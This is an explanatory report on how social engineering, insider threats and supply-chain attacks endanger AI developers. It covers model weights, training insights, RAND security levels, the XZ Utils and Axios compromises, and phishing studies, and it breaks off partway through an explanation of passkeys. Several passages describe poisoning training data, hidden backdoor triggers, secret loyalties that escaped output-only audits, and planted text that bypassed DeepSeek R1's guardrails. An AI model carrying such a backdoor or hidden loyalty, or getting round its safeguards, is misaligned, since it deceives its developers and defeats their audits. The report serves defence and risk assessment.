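# Social engineering, insider threats and supply-chain risk in AI development and deployment

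## What is at risk and how attackers reach it

Social engineering, insider threats and supply-chain compromise are ways of stealing or tampering with an artificial intelligence (AI) system without breaking its technical defences. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or approval. An insider has legitimate access and does harm with it, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the organisation gets from outside, such as a dataset, software package or hosting service. All three are old problems in computer security, but they take an unusual form for AI developers because a finished model is a set of files that is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and because nobody can tell everything the model will do by reading those files.

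### The stages of an AI system's life

A large model begins with text, code and images that a developer gathers from the web, buys or commissions. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts this data well. A shorter phase, post-training, uses smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to shape how the model answers. Testers then probe the model, staff release it, and servers run it for customers.

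Published schemes divide this sequence differently. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, has four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate), while guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) separates data collection, model building and model validation. The five stages below are divided at the points where access passes to different people and machines.

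| Stage | People with access | Machines and outside inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data engineers, hired annotators, data vendors | Web crawlers, public datasets, public code |
| Training | Researchers, engineers, system administrators | Training code, open-source packages, computing clusters |
| Testing | Internal evaluators, invited outside testers | Test suites, other models that grade answers |
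| Release | Staff who approve and publish models | Build systems, model repositories |
| Operation | Operations staff, hosting providers, customers | Servers, AI agents with tools and accounts |

How much access an attacker needs for data poisoning (planting examples in training data to change what a model learns) depends on the stage of training. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a crawler collects it, so poisoning can begin without inside access to the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot be sure that the text will survive filtering. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it, but that access may also let them read the filters and write examples that pass them.

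### The assets

An attacker may want a model's weights, the algorithmic insights behind them, the training data, the code, the credentials that give access to all of these, or control over the model's behaviour.

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model immediately and train it further without repeating the research. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model, because a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply them to every model that follows. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had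 no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but technical insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and many staff need them to do their jobs. Some insights take only a few sentences to explain, so a company that has secured its weights can still lose an important technique if a researcher describes it in conversation at a conference.

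Training data and code have commercial value, and stealing them makes later attacks easier. A thief who has copied the code that filters training data can test poisoned examples against it in private until some get through.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular person or program. A token is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and systems generally treat whoever presents a valid one as its rightful holder. Credentials are seldom the attacker's final goal, but they give access to almost everything else, and people leave them unprotected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub contain such unprotected secrets.

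### Theft and alteration

Theft copies an asset and leaves the original where it was. Alteration changes the asset, and the owner goes on using it. Security engineers call protection against theft confidentiality and protection against alteration integrity. Practitioners worry about both. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than twenty leaders and experts, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance. (Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers.)

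Copying the weights of a large model means moving a great deal of data, which network monitoring can detect. Someone can reveal a training method in conversation without leaving such a trace. Altering a model can also escape detection, because a compromised model's file can pass all the standard checks.

One of those checks uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. A developer can record the hash of the approved weights and later recompute it from the weights on the server, where a mismatch would reveal a swapped model. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash defeats this check, a problem that digital signatures address. The publisher uses a private key,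 which nobody else should hold, to produce a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. National cyber agencies in Britain, America, Australia and New Zealand recommend hashes for data in storage and transit, and signatures on approved revisions of datasets, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*.

Both checks compare a file with an approved version. If an attacker tampered with the model before approval, for instance by poisoning its training data, the developer unknowingly records the poisoned model's hash and signs it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a fixed hash also cannot protect the weights during training, because they change constantly.

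Inspecting the model itself may not reveal tampering. A reviewer can read the instructions in an ordinary program, but a model learns its behaviour from examples, and poisoned examples may leave no obvious mark in the weights. The attacker may also have installed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so tests that never include the trigger will not expose it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained small demonstrations of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, into openly available models, and that audits that looked only at the models' outputs failed to detect them.

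Cruder alterations are much easier to find. Developers can see weights that have been set to zero. Adding random noise to the weights makes the model's error rate jump, which developers can notice by comparing the model with the copies and measurements they saved during training. Testers can detect a broad political slant by asking enough political questions.

Few cases of hidden alteration are publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne cite one outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that a US intelligence research programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They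 also write that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, so the failure to find an attack is weaker evidence about the largest models than about small ones.

### The three routes

The three routes differ in whose trust the attacker exploits. In social engineering, an honest person unknowingly helps the attacker, for example by typing a password into a false login page, explaining a training run to a supposed recruiter, or approving a request that seems to come from a manager. On the insider route, the harm comes through access or knowledge that the organisation gave someone. When a supplier is compromised, the harm arrives inside something the organisation chose to bring in.

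Software is the supplier route that people outside the field find hardest to picture. A dependency is a package that another program needs to work. Packages have dependencies of their own, so installing one may bring in dozens more, written by people the installer has never heard of. Much of this happens in a build pipeline, the automated system that fetches dependencies, tests code, assembles it and publishes the result. The pipeline often holds powerful credentials because it must be able to publish, and it runs outside code without anyone watching each step.

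Drawing on twenty experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated social engineering, exposed credentials, former employees and software supply-chain compromise as feasible for an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000, mainly because these attacks succeed through mistakes by the people and organisations defending against them. The ratings are expert judgements rather than incident counts, and an attack that an amateur can attempt may still fail most of the time. Even so, they are a reason to fix ordinary lapses before spending heavily on exotic threats.

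### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. Former employees are a significant risk to algorithmic insights because they can still remember them after their accounts are cancelled.

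Malicious insiders intend to cause harm. Some want money or revenge, some act from ideology, and some work for a foreign intelligence service, which may have trained them to be strong candidates before they applied. Banerjee and Aarne observe that an executive can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while a junior researcher has direct access to data and training systems and attracts less notice.

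Coerced insiders act deliberately but under threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common method in which the attacker talks someone into a small, seemingly harmless breach, then reveals that it was serious, possibly criminal, and threatens exposure unless the person keeps cooperating. CISA's list of insider threat types has no separate entry for coercion and attributes intentional harm to personal gain or grievance. The omission matters in practice because a coerced employee, unlike a malicious one, may be looking for a safe way to confess.

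Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA divides them into the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them, and the accidental, who make an honest mistake such as sending a document to the wrong address. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* recommends better training and procedures to address mistakes, and getting people who have stopped taking care more engaged in their work.

### Two hard cases

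Someone who steals an employee's account through a convincing false login page uses an insider's access but is not an insider, because the organisation never granted them access. It is less clear whether the employee counts as an insider threat. CISA lists clicking a link in a phishing email (a message that poses as a trusted sender) among accidental insider threats, and Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, in Security Magazine, lists compromised insiders alongside malicious and negligent ones. It seems more useful to call the theft an outside attack through a deceived person, and to add "careless insider" only where the employee broke a rule, such as by sharing a password. Using that label more widely would mean blaming people for being deceived, and people who expect blame are slower to report.

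Rex Booth, head of security at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that malice and simple error are very hard to tell apart when someone is using legitimate credentials. The distinction is therefore of little help during an attack, and defenders need some controls that limit what an account can do no matter who is using it.

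A volunteer who maintains a popular open-source package for years and then adds malicious code to it is a malicious insider to the project, but a supplier to an AI developer that uses the package. The volunteer has no contract with the developer, no badge and no account on its systems. CISA's category of third-party threats does not quite fit the volunteer either, since it typically covers contractors and vendors that the organisation has given some access. Yet the volunteer's code may run on the developer's most sensitive machines. The defences available to each organisation depend on its relationship to the volunteer. The project can review the volunteer's changes or withdraw the right to publish. The AI developer can do neither, so it has to control which versions it accepts and what the package can reach once installed.

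### How the routes combine

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attacks usually chain several methods together. In an invented example, a volunteer maintains a small package that reads configuration files. She receives a message that appears to come from the site that distributes the package, asking her to confirm her account, and she enters her password and one-time code on a copy of the login page. The attacker signs in as her and publishes a new version with a few added lines of code.

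A researcher at an AI company updates his tools, which also installs the attacker's version of a package as a dependency. His computer checks the package's hash, which matches because the attacker published the hash along with the file. A signature would have helped only if the attacker couldn't reach the maintainer's signing key. The attacker's code runs with the researcher's permissions, searches his files for credentials and sends off what it finds. This includes a token for the company's model repository that he had saved in a plain text file against company policy.

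By this point the attacker has used a deceived maintainer, a compromised supplier and a careless insider. The token is enough to download the weights. If it also permits uploads, the attacker can replace the approved model with an altered one, and the company will notice only if it checks the new file against a hash stored elsewhere. The repository's log will show the download and any upload as the work of one employee with a valid token.

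## Deciding which attackers to defend against

An organisation cannot stop every attacker, so it has to choose which ones to stop. Before choosing, it needs to list its assets and every person, program and supplier that can read or change each one. It can then decide which attackers to stop and rank the routes they could take. A security team that starts by ranking attacks will probably rank only the ones it already knows.

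### Listing assets and access

A list of assets needs more specific entries than "the model". A training recipe needs separate entries for the code, the documents and the people who know it, because encrypting the documents doesn't stop a developer from talking. Weights need an entry for every copy, including backups and forgotten test copies. It also helps to note how long an insight will stay valuable, since rivals may discover some techniques themselves within weeks.

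A company that runs a publicly downloadable model should still list it as an asset to protect. The weights aren't secret, but an attacker could alter the company's copy.

The access list should record separately who can read each asset and who can change it. It should include programs, which are easy to overlook. For example, an AI coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may reveal a restricted technique to an employee who cannot open the repository it came from. The list should also include backup services, hosting companies, the build pipeline, and administrators who lack access but could grant it to themselves.

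### Five kinds of attacker

The scale below comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a guide to preventing the theft of advanced models. It sorts attacks into operational capacity (OC) categories by the resources behind a single operation. Each category includes the capabilities of the weaker ones.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
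| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
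| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

RAND put insiders in the same category as criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider may have little money or hacking skill, but starts with access that an outsider might spend months trying to get. An organisation that aims to stop only OC1 and OC2 has therefore decided not to defend against its own staff.

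Which attackers to defend against depends partly on who could use the asset, though a thief who cannot train models could still sell a stolen training method to someone who can. Companies in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations within their own borders will find it harder to defend themselves than RAND's analysis implies. A law or contract may also require a minimum level of protection.

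### From attack routes to security levels

An attack vector is a single technique that moves an attacker closer to the target. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to networks or signals (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence (the intelligence services' term for getting information through people).

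At least eleven of the 38 attack methods involve people or suppliers. The human intelligence category covers bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the organisation itself (for example, by investing in it), and using access that the organisation has approved. The supply-chain category covers outside services and equipment, outside code, and vendors who hold sensitive information. The credentials category includes social engineering and carelessly exposed credentials, and the category for AI-specific attacks includes deliberate tampering with machine-learning components.

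With help from experts, RAND scored how feasible each attack vector is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that vector. Security level 3 (SL3) is thus the set of protections that should stop an OC3 attacker. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which extend RAND's levels for model weights to cover algorithmic insights. The table lists the main requirements concerning people and suppliers, with each row adding to those above it.

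| Level | Staff with access to weights | Suppliers | Additions for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic training, least privilege, a second proof of identity at login | A check of software's reputation before use | Confidentiality agreements that name insights |
| 2 | Weights only on servers, regular training, drills | Reviews of vendors' security | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
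| 3 | An insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that hinder copying | A software inventory, suppliers as secure as the organisation | Screening of new staff, separate groups with codenames, review of dependencies |
| 4 | Occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors | Strict lists of permitted applications, a published standard for secure software builds | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, limits on travel and remote work, no externally hosted coding assistants |
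| 5 | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for key staff | Software and hardware made internally or by extremely reliable suppliers | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, different suppliers for different groups |

SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, so that the failure of one layer does not expose the weights. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

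### Why insights are harder to protect

The SL2 rule that weights stay on servers keeps them off laptops and out of home offices, where a thief might otherwise find them. No equivalent rule works for insights, because they are spread too widely. Limiting how much data can leave a server, which is another measure for protecting weights, does little to protect a technique that fits into a few lines of code.

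Surveillance is a greater concern when attackers want a training technique than when they want the weights. A glimpse of an employee's screen might help someone steal the weights by revealing a password, but it could reveal the whole of a training technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies, in which testers succeeded in 91% of their attempts to capture sensitive information just by looking.

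Their list has 44 vectors. They describe six as new: looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, former employees, elicitation (drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation), and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights. They describe the other 38 as inherited from the earlier list, but the two lists don't fully match. Seduction appears only in the later list, and password guessing only in the earlier one. The rise from 38 to 44 is therefore a poor measure of how much greater the risk is.

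Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. An organisation can set different targets for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. But it cannot protect its insights while neglecting its weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques that produced it.

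### How much the number of people matters

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much an organisation gains by cutting the number of people with access. Suppose each person has a yearly probability *p* of being compromised, whether by deception, bribery or threats. The probability that a given person gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the probability that all *n* people do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one compromise is:

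1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person with access independently has a 0.2% chance of being compromised in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is about 55% with 400 people and about 8% with 40. Keeping all 400 but cutting each person's chance tenfold also gives about 8%. Removing access from people who rarely use it is likely to be cheaper.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes building restricted interfaces that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it easily. Most researchers would then no longer count towards *n*, at least for the risk of copying the weights.

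Treating each person's risk of compromise as independent is misleading when a single event can compromise many people at once. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over a software tool that every employee uses. Cutting the number of people with access from 400 to 40 leaves that 1% unchanged. The assumption is even more misleading for two-person approval. If two approvers each have an independent 0.2% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised that year is one in 250,000. If both use the vulnerable tool, the chance is at least one in 100.

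The other problem is that when only 40 people have access, a determined attacker can concentrate on them. If that raised each person's yearly chance of being compromised to 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 33%, which is better than 55% but much worse than 8%. The people who keep access may also be the administrators and senior researchers whom attackers already most wanted to target.

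The formula also applies to repeated attacks. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the overall chance of success rises when many operations are likely. If an attack has a 2% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, fifty independent attempts have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A low score is therefore not a good reason to ignore an attack that can easily be repeated.

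### Ranking the routes

Once an organisation has chosen which attacker to defend against, it can rank each attack route by how feasible it is for that attacker, how much of the asset it would expose and how well existing defences block it. Published scores need adjusting before the organisation uses them in this ranking. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and counted an attack as successful if it contributed to a theft, even if it did not reach the weights by itself.

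An attacker needs only one complete route, so extra protection on one route does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent defences against malicious code can still lose its model weights if a second copy is poorly guarded. It should usually close that gap before improving defences that already work.

In the 2026 ratings, the experts who thought software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs considered hardware tampering much harder for OC1 and OC2, who generally lack the necessary physical access or contacts with manufacturers. A company aiming for ISL2 should therefore examine its software packages before its chips.

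### How far to trust the ratings

Both the 2024 and 2026 ratings are expert judgements. For the 2024 ratings, RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them as specialists in insider threats, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores roughly represent the middle of their opinions. Of the twenty experts behind the 2026 ratings, three had expertise in human intelligence and one in supply-chain attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so individual ratings cannot be checked there.

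RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their views varied widely on supply-chain attacks and human intelligence operations, which matter most for this report. They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

RAND defends its method by saying that it looked for evidence of real attacks using each vector and disregarded ratings that known cases contradicted. It also argues that relying only on detected attacks would understate the danger, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. That is a good reason to consult experts, but the same secrecy leaves outsiders with little evidence to correct the experts' mistakes.

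Both frameworks deal only with theft, so an organisation worried about backdoors or sabotage has to do a separate analysis. They also define attackers by people, time and money. As AI agents take over more of the work of hacking, one person with $1,000 may be able to do more than the OC1 definition suggests. The workshop behind the insight levels took place in May 2025, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that their assessments will need revisiting as capabilities advance.

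The benchmarks are also limited by design. They describe the measures that experts would expect at each level, but they are not a compliance standard and do not rank the measures within a level. RAND describes this as a compromise between a rigid list, which can distract an organisation from its own needs, and a very flexible framework, which lets organisations reach very different ideas of what is secure. Those differences matter when the public would bear some of the harm. The benchmarks are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying security. A company that repeatedly falls short of the SL3 benchmark probably isn't ready for OC3 attackers, but meeting it does not prove that the company would stop them.

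### The cost in research speed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how security restrictions burden research with an invented researcher who selects training data and wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. With no restrictions, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared to see the recipe prepares the summary and sends it through a logged channel, which alerts the monitoring staff. ISL4 adds approval by two people and a hidden marker that identifies her copy. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare her answer, a security officer reviews it, and it arrives on a storage device.

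Each security step reduces what a thief could learn by compromising a researcher's account, but it also slows down answers to routine questions. Researchers who expect a long wait may stop asking, and a company would find that loss hard to measure.

The experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth this cost, though both sides generally accepted that strict measures are expensive and that the security need is real. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the decision to each organisation, since it depends on how valuable the insight is and who is likely to want it. They expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to cause noticeable constraints, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how an organisation works, so it makes sense to apply ISL2 widely and reserve the highest levels for a few insights.

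Organisations that wait for a clear threat before deciding may act too late, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to arrange. RAND generally recommends getting one security level working well before investing in the next, but organisations that must climb several levels within a few years may need to start on the slowest measures while still putting the basic ones in place.

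## Protecting staff and maintainers from deception

An attacker can try to deceive an AI company's researchers, support staff or cleaners. The attacker can also target the volunteers who maintain the open-source packages the company installs, whom it neither employs nor trains. The company therefore needs measures that still work after an attacker has deceived someone.

### How an approach looks to its target

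A phishing message usually asks for something routine. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warned that someone on Slack was posing as a well-known Linux Foundation leader, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* (2026). The impostor's link led developers to a fake Google sign-in page, which took their password and verification code and then asked them to install a false security certificate. Once installed, the certificate allowed the attacker to intercept encrypted traffic.

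Help-desk scams target the support worker. The caller gives a real employee's name, claims to have lost their phone, and says they need a new password or login device before a meeting starts. Security questions about a manager's name or a start date don't help much, because many people post these details on networking sites. The real employee isn't on the call and may not hear of it until later.

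Cloned voices and faces make such requests more convincing. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used fabricated voices and images against it. A finance employee in Hong Kong had joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues and then transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million). Attackers can clone researchers' voices and faces from recordings of their talks and podcast interviews. Staff can check whether the real person made the request, and they shouldn't have to judge whether a face looks natural, because the fakes keep improving.

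False recruiters have an obvious reason to ask what someone works on, and candidates expect to answer. They may also ask a candidate to install an interview program or run a coding test, either of which can contain malware. (Impostors also apply for jobs themselves, which is a matter for hiring checks.)

Some attackers take time to befriend their targets. OpenAI tells its staff about a scenario in which a spy comes to a San Francisco playground with a child, tries to befriend an employee there and asks about work. Mint described the scenario in October 2026 in an article by Wall Street Journal reporters. OpenAI also warns staff about outsiders who offer them money, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce them. It tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case an attacker has recruited a kitchen or cleaning worker.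 Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

These are teaching examples relayed by unnamed sources, and the article gives no figures on how often these approaches happen or whether the training helps. The precautions are easy to take, but hiding a logo doesn't stop an attacker who found the employee's name on a research paper, and few people can treat every friendly parent as a suspect. It seems more workable to ask staff to tell the security team when a new acquaintance keeps asking about the details of their work, and for the team to accept these reports without proof.

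### XZ Utils: trust built over two years

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses the project's public emails and record of code changes to reconstruct how an attacker won Collin's trust.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. The next month a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

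Kumar then wrote that the maintainer had lost interest and that nothing would progress until a new one took over. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of June 2022 Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Tan could change the code directly by December, and published a first release in March 2023.

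In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way into a computer, and concealed it in test files that people could not read as ordinary code. On several Linux distributions, the altered library ran inside the program that handles remote logins, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines without logging in. Tan and some newly created accounts then pressed distributors to adopt the new version. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora by 28 March, when the engineer Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately. He published a warning the next day.

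Cox names no real person or government behind Tan. He notes that many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and thinks they were probably fakes. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that this is widely believed, but adds that criticism of slow maintainers is not uncommon in open source. So Collin would have had trouble telling the campaign from ordinary complaints. Neither Collin nor Tan answered questions from The Intercept (2024).

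Stronger login security would not have stopped this attack, because Collin knowingly gave access to someone who seemed to have earned it. An alert published by the Linux Foundation describes support for maintainers as the primary deterrent against such takeovers, though it says ordinary security practices will not stop a persistent attacker. A company that depends on a package maintained by one tired volunteer can offer money or an engineer's time. This gives the volunteer a reason to refuse help from strangers, but it doesn't prove that the next helper is honest.

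### Axios: a false software update

Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 70 million downloads a week. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published an account of how attackers deceived him. Solar Designer (2026) quoted this account at length in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a post on a security mailing list.

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. They invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels that shared its LinkedIn posts, and what he now presumes were fake profiles of its team and of other open-source maintainers. Several people seemed to take part in the Microsoft Teams call that followed. A message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, thinking it was part of Teams, and it gave the attackers control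 of his machine. Saayman writes that they had cloned the founder's likeness, but he doesn't say how, so it is unclear whether they used live deepfake video.

The attackers took his credentials for npm, the registry that distributes the package. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 they published a version of axios with a malicious dependency, and a second about forty minutes later. Users soon posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Hijack Axios npm Package to Spread RATs* reports that a collaborator noticed the attack but lacked the permissions to revoke that account's access, and had to ask npm for help. The registry removed both versions at 03:15.

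Google and Microsoft both attribute the Axios attack to a group linked to North Korea. Google's *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) names UNC1069, a financially motivated group, because the malware descends from a program the group had used before and the servers overlap with its earlier operations. Microsoft (2026) names Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state actor, and says that this label overlaps with Google's. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* assesses with medium confidence that the same group compromised the npm packages debug and chalk in September 2025, also by deceiving a maintainer. It compares the method used in these attacks with that of the XZ Utils attack, but does not attribute the XZ Utils attack to the group. These attributions are the companies'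 technical judgements, and none identifies the people who spoke to Saayman.

Attackers tried the same approach on other maintainers, who refused. The Hacker News (2026) describes how they invited Pelle Wessman, a maintainer of the testing tool mocha, to record a podcast. The fake recording site displayed an error and offered an app to fix it. Wessman refused to run the app or to type in a command they suggested instead, and the attackers deleted the conversation. Jean Burellier, who contributes to the Node.js project, declined a fake Teams update and proposed another time for the call. The attackers removed him from their Slack workspaces.

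Neither man had to prove that he was talking to an impostor. A rule against installing anything at a caller's request works even when the imitation is perfect, and a legitimate caller loses only a few minutes while the employee gets the update from the company's own software catalogue. These refusals don't show how often the attack fails, because people who fell for it have less reason to come forward.

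Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles* quotes a researcher at the security company Socket, who said the approach was neither urgent nor suspicious and the attackers would schedule a call, then put it off for a week. Staff who have learned to look for urgent messages with odd spelling would have noticed nothing wrong.

### What experiments say about AI and training

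Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. The share of recipients who clicked a link was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human correction. In an experiment that some of the same researchers published a year earlier, with 112 participants, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by a model alone, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote by a set method.

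With about 25 people in each group, the later experiment was too small to distinguish a 54% click rate from 56%. It does suggest that AI had removed most of the labour of tailoring messages, so attackers no longer have to reserve them for a few important targets. But the experiment measured only clicks, and clicking a link doesn't by itself reveal a password. The participants had also volunteered for a study, and the experiment included no company mail filters or login controls. The success rate against staff at an AI laboratory could be much lower, or higher for researchers who publish a lot about themselves.

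In cases like axios, conversation matters more than a single email. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The study also compared the AI with professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

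The conversations took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't use the voice and presence they normally rely on. Changing one's mind or giving to charity also breaks no rule, whereas an employee who describes a secret training method usually knows the employer forbids it. The study makes it plausible that an AI could keep up weeks of friendly messages with many targets at once, but it didn't test whether laboratory staff would then reveal a secret or install a file.

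Training is the usual defence against phishing, but the best evidence on it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health received ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees in the training groups saw teaching material as soon as they fell for a simulated attack, while a control group saw none. The training groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference.

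Most employees spent less than a minute on the phishing training material. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. The content of the test email had a much larger effect. About 2% of employees clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A company's click rate may therefore fall just because it sent easier tests.

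Hospital staff are not AI researchers, and the trial used mass emails rather than calls or slow acquaintance. It gives no verdict on OpenAI's playground story. It does count against relying on standard email training as the main defence for any large workforce, and so does the at-least-one formula. If an attacker targets 200 staff and each independently has a 5% chance of being deceived, the chance of at least one success is:

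1 − 0.95^200 > 99.9%

If better training lowers each person's chance of being deceived to 2%, the chance that at least one of 200 people is deceived is still about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). To get that below 10%, the company would need an individual failure rate of about one in 1,900. Going from 5% to 2% does little to keep out an attacker who needs only one account, but it cuts the expected number of victims from ten to four and leaves more people who might report the message.

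### Why passkeys defeat a false login page

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, like those used for digital signatures. The private key stays on the owner's phone or laptop, or in an encrypted store that the owner's devices share. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same job and is designed never to release the private key.

1. When an employee registers with a site, the device creates a key pair for that site's domain (its web address, such as example.com). The device keeps the private key and the site stores the public one.
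2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, known as a challenge.
3. The browser gives the device the challenge and the domain of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a private key belonging to that domain. If it has one, it asks the owner for a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs the challenge together with the domain information.
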